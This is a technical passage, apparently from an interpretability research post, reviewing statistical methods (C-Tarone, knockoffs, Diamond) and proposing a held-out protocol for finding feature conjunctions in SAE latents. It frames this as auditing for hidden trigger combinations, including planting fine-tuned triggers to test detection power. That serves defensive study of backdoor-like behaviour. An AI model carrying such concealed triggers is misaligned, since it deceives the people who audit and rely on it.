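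All of these methods treat a latent as either on or off. *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features* (Sugiyama and Borgwardt, 2017) extends Tarone's idea to graded values with a method called C-Tarone. It ranks each feature's values across the examples, rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and, for each example, multiplies the ranks of the features in a set. The average product across examples replaces the set's frequency. With five examples, for instance, this average is 0.375 if two features rise together and 0.125 if one falls as the other rises. Sugiyama and Borgwardt derive a lower limit on the p-value from the average, so C-Tarone can skip untestable sets as before.

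Splitting each feature at its median can make a correlated and an uncorrelated pair of features look identical. C-Tarone's results agreed better than this method's with the feature combinations in a decision tree trained on the same data. The tree is a weak standard, because it may itself miss interactions or include irrelevant features.

C-Tarone's test is also stricter than it needs to be, because it treats the products as if they were all 0 or 1. For two independent features with evenly spread values, the product's variance is about 0.049, but the test uses 0.1875. When there is no association, the test statistic is therefore about a quarter of its intended size. This prevents false discoveries but also makes the test miss real ones.

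C-Tarone would add little for sparse SAE latents, because most of their activations are exactly zero and therefore tied. If a latent is active on 0.3% of tokens and all the zeros share the lowest rank, every active token has a rank above 0.997, so the ranks are almost the same as on/off values.

### Knockoffs

Complex models rarely provide a trustworthy p-value for each feature. Knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, control the FDR without p-values. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no extra information about the outcome. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

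The researcher trains a model on the features and their knockoffs together and computes a statistic for each feature:

W = importance of the feature − importance of its knockoff

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The "knockoff+" rule reports features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

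(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 features have W above 0.2 and three have W below −0.2, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, so the researcher can report the 40 features at a target FDR of 0.1.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the rule must report at least ten features or none when the target is 0.1. If a model had a single dangerous conjunction, an auditor would get an empty list, however strong the evidence for it.

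### Why interactions need a different control

A researcher can use knockoffs to find interactions by scoring every pair of features, including pairs that contain knockoffs, and using the knockoff pairs as controls. With 30 original features, there are 435 pairs of originals, 870 pairs of one original and one knockoff (excluding pairs of a feature and its own knockoff), and 435 pairs of knockoffs.

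Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, found that using pairs with knockoffs as controls fails with standard interaction scores, because those scores are high when both features are important individually. If a model's output is roughly 5x₁ + 5x₂, for example, the pair x₁ and x₂ may get a high score even though they do not interact. Every control pair contains at least one knockoff, which the model mostly ignores, so control pairs score lower. The researcher sees no control pairs near the top of the ranking and wrongly concludes that the features in the top pair interact.

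*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) had earlier addressed this by dividing each pair's score by the square root of the product of the two features' individual scores. For example, a pair score of 12 for features with individual scores of 9 and 4 becomes 12/6 = 2. This works best if false pair scores grow in proportion to that square root.

The 2024 method, Diamond, learns the relationship from the data. It models the raw score e of each pair as

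e(i, j) = s(i, j) + g(eᵢ) + h(eⱼ) + bias + noise

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the features' individual scores, g and h are flexible curves, and the bias covers anything about the two features that raises the score regardless of the model's predictions. The researcher fits the curves and the bias across all pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose features are individually important. Subtracting the fit leaves s, the estimate of the interaction. Chen and colleagues call this step distillation. It could also remove part of a real interaction, because a feature that interacts strongly usually has a high individual score.

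For each possible threshold, Diamond then estimates the FDR as

(pairs with one knockoff − pairs with two knockoffs) / original pairs

counting only pairs with s above the threshold. The subtraction is necessary because there are twice as many pairs with one knockoff as original pairs. If 20 original pairs, five pairs with one knockoff and one pair with two knockoffs exceed the threshold, the estimate is 4/20 = 0.2. The formula has no added 1, so Diamond can report a single pair, but it also lacks the safety margin that the 1 provides when the list is short.

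### How well Diamond works

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on the ten artificial functions that Tsang and colleagues used for Neural Interaction Detection. They added 20 irrelevant features to the original ten, generated 20,000 samples, and repeated each experiment 20 times with a target FDR of 0.2. Diamond kept the average FDR below the target with neural networks, transformers, tree-based models and factorization machines. Without distillation, the FDR exceeded the target.

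Three simpler methods also exceeded it. Two computed p-values by permutation, then applied Benjamini–Hochberg in one case and Benjamini–Yekutieli in the other. Benjamini–Yekutieli controls the FDR under any dependence if the p-values are valid, so the p-values must have been invalid, perhaps because the permutations removed the features' separate effects along with their interactions. The third method estimated an FDR for each feature individually and gave each pair the higher of its two features' values, which fails when both features are important but do not interact.

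Chen and colleagues also tried crude knockoffs, which they made by shuffling each feature's values separately. Shuffling removes any correlations between features, but Diamond still controlled the FDR, though it found fewer of the real interactions. The description of the simulations suggests that the 30 features were independent. If so, there were no correlations to lose and the shuffled copies were valid knockoffs, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness. The simulations therefore don't show how Diamond performs on strongly correlated features, and SAE latents are often strongly correlated.

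Chen and colleagues used 36 biochemical measurements to predict which of 7,809 DNA sequences switch on genes in fruit fly embryos. A list of known physical interactions included three of the top five interactions from their basic neural network and all of the top five from a transformer. The list is incomplete, so the basic network's other two could also be real.

DeepROCK and Diamond look only for pairwise interactions between a model's inputs. In the simulations, Chen and colleagues counted a three-way product such as x₈x₉x₁₀ as three correct pairs. If Diamond reports those three pairs, a researcher cannot tell whether they come from one three-way conjunction or three separate interactions. Diamond may also report that A and C interact when the direct interactions are between A and B and between B and C.

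Diamond would also be hard to scale. With 32,768 latents and their knockoffs, it would have to score about 2.1 billion pairs. Including the knockoffs would raise the number of possible triples from 5.9 trillion to about 47 trillion.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to internal features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled as positive or negative and an SAE with 32,768 latents for the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a knockoff of each, and trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 latents and knockoffs. At a target FDR of 0.1, the knockoff filter selected 129 latents.

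The guarantee assumes that the latents follow a Gaussian distribution, which fits sparse latents badly. For example, if a latent is active at strength 1 on 1% of sentences and zero on the rest, a Gaussian knockoff with the same mean and variance is negative 46% of the time and practically never reaches 0.5. The original column is mostly zeros and the knockoff column is not, so swapping them changes the joint distribution, and the true FDR could be higher or lower than 0.1. The error may be small for common latents, because with thousands of sentences a classifier of this kind depends mostly on means and correlations, which the knockoffs match.

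Enkhbayar's knockoffs can also lose power when latents overlap. One number controls how far every knockoff may differ from its original, and the most redundant combination of latents limits that number. If the latents have equal variance and just two of the 512 have a correlation of 0.99, every knockoff has a correlation of about 0.98 or more with its original. A classifier can then hardly distinguish latents from their knockoffs, so the method loses power for all the latents.

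The filter is a more serious limitation for finding conjunctions. Among the ten highest-scoring latents, the lowest average activation was about 0.1. To match it, a latent active on only 0.3% of sentences would need to average about 33 when active. The filter is therefore likely to remove latents for rare combinations before the test begins. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss rare but important features.

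Even among the common latents, a latent that isn't selected may still carry relevant signal. The method can miss it because there are too few data or because another latent carries the same information. The result therefore doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal. Knockoffs are also random, and Enkhbayar used a single seed, so another draw might have selected a different set.

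The study tested latents one at a time, so it could have detected a conjunction that had its own common latent, but not two latents that predict sentiment only in combination. Products of pairs of latents could be added as features to find such cases, but each product's knockoff would also have to preserve the product's relationship with its two parts. Otherwise, the parts' separate effects will look like an interaction.

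Like Enkhbayar, Guo and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to one method for ranking latents. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured interventions on another 1,755. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Controlling the FDR would not have revealed this, because it limits errors about association, not about the effects of interventions. Both studies tested single latents, and there seems to be no published method that controls the FDR for interactions among SAE latents.

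### A protocol for internal features

Until such a method exists, a researcher can control errors reliably by using different data for each stage. Hämäläinen and Webb describe the basic version, hold-out evaluation, in which a researcher searches one part of the data and tests the results on the rest. The search can use any method, including ones with no statistical guarantee, because the correction only has to cover the sets tested on the held-out data.

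For a language model, the researcher would divide the documents into three parts, without splitting near-copies or prompts from the same template across parts. Before looking at the second part, they should fix the target, the scale of the response, the activation cutoffs and the test.

The researcher searches the first part of the data for promising pairs and triples of features, using a greedy search, itemset mining or the network's weights, and keeps the best 1,000. Keeping 500 of each prevents near-identical triples from crowding out the pairs. It also helps to merge sets that are active on almost the same tokens.

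The researcher then tests each candidate's interaction contrast on the second part of the data, with whole documents as the units. The Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Because the list of candidates is now fixed, the researcher can also look for documents that fill the rare cells, or write new ones. For a pair of features, the number of documents needed depends on the size of the effect. If the target is active in 1% of documents with neither feature, 3% and 4% of those with one, and 60% of those with both, roughly 30 documents in each of the four cells give an 80% chance of passing. If the rates are 1%, 4%, 5% and 20%, the same chance requires about 430 per cell.

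A researcher who can accept some false candidates at this stage could use Benjamini–Hochberg instead, or Benjamini–Yekutieli if the candidates overlap in complicated ways. With a target FDR of 0.1 and 40 reported interactions, about four would typically be false.

**Intervention.** On the third part, the researcher takes prompts in which all of a candidate's features are active, removes every combination of those features in turn, and computes the contrast for each prompt. If a candidate has no real effect and its contrasts are equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that ten independent prompts all give the predicted sign is ½¹⁰, or about 0.001. This is just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125 for 40 candidates, so each candidate needs at least ten independent prompts, and preferably many more. Testing 40 pairs on 50 prompts each takes only 8,000 runs.

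Rescaling makes almost any two features interact slightly, so the contrast should be both statistically significant and larger than the contrasts of nearly all random pairs of similarly active latents on the same prompts. A candidate that passes the second stage but fails the third may be a by-product that later layers ignore, or a real conjunction whose latents capture the underlying features poorly.

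If the results are disappointing and the researcher adjusts the search on the first part, the second part can no longer serve as an independent test, because its results have influenced the choice of candidates. The researcher needs new documents for the next round, unless they divided the 5% error rate among the rounds in advance.

The protocol limits false discoveries, but an empty list could still mean that it misses most real conjunctions. The researcher can estimate how many it misses by planting artificial ones. The easiest way is to choose three existing latents and create a target that is usually active when all three are, with some noise. If the search and test recover 60 of 100 such targets, their power is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50–70%. If they recover none, their power is probably below 3%, and an empty list for the real model is very weak evidence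 that it has no conjunctions.

Targets built from latents are easier to find than real conjunctions, because building them assumes that the SAE has represented every part correctly. A harder test defines the target by what the text contains, such as a chemistry request from a self-described teacher, so that absorption and missing latents count against the method. Testing the intervention stage as well requires changing the network itself, for instance by fine-tuning copies of it to respond to chosen combinations. These combinations should vary in rarity and strength, since a method that finds common two-part triggers may miss rare three-part ones.

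The researcher should also plant decoys, which are targets that respond to the same features separately but not jointly. Standard interaction scores gave false results on such targets in Chen and colleagues' simulations. If the protocol reports interactions for more of the decoys than the chosen error rate allows, the researcher needs to fix the test before trusting its discoveries in the real model.
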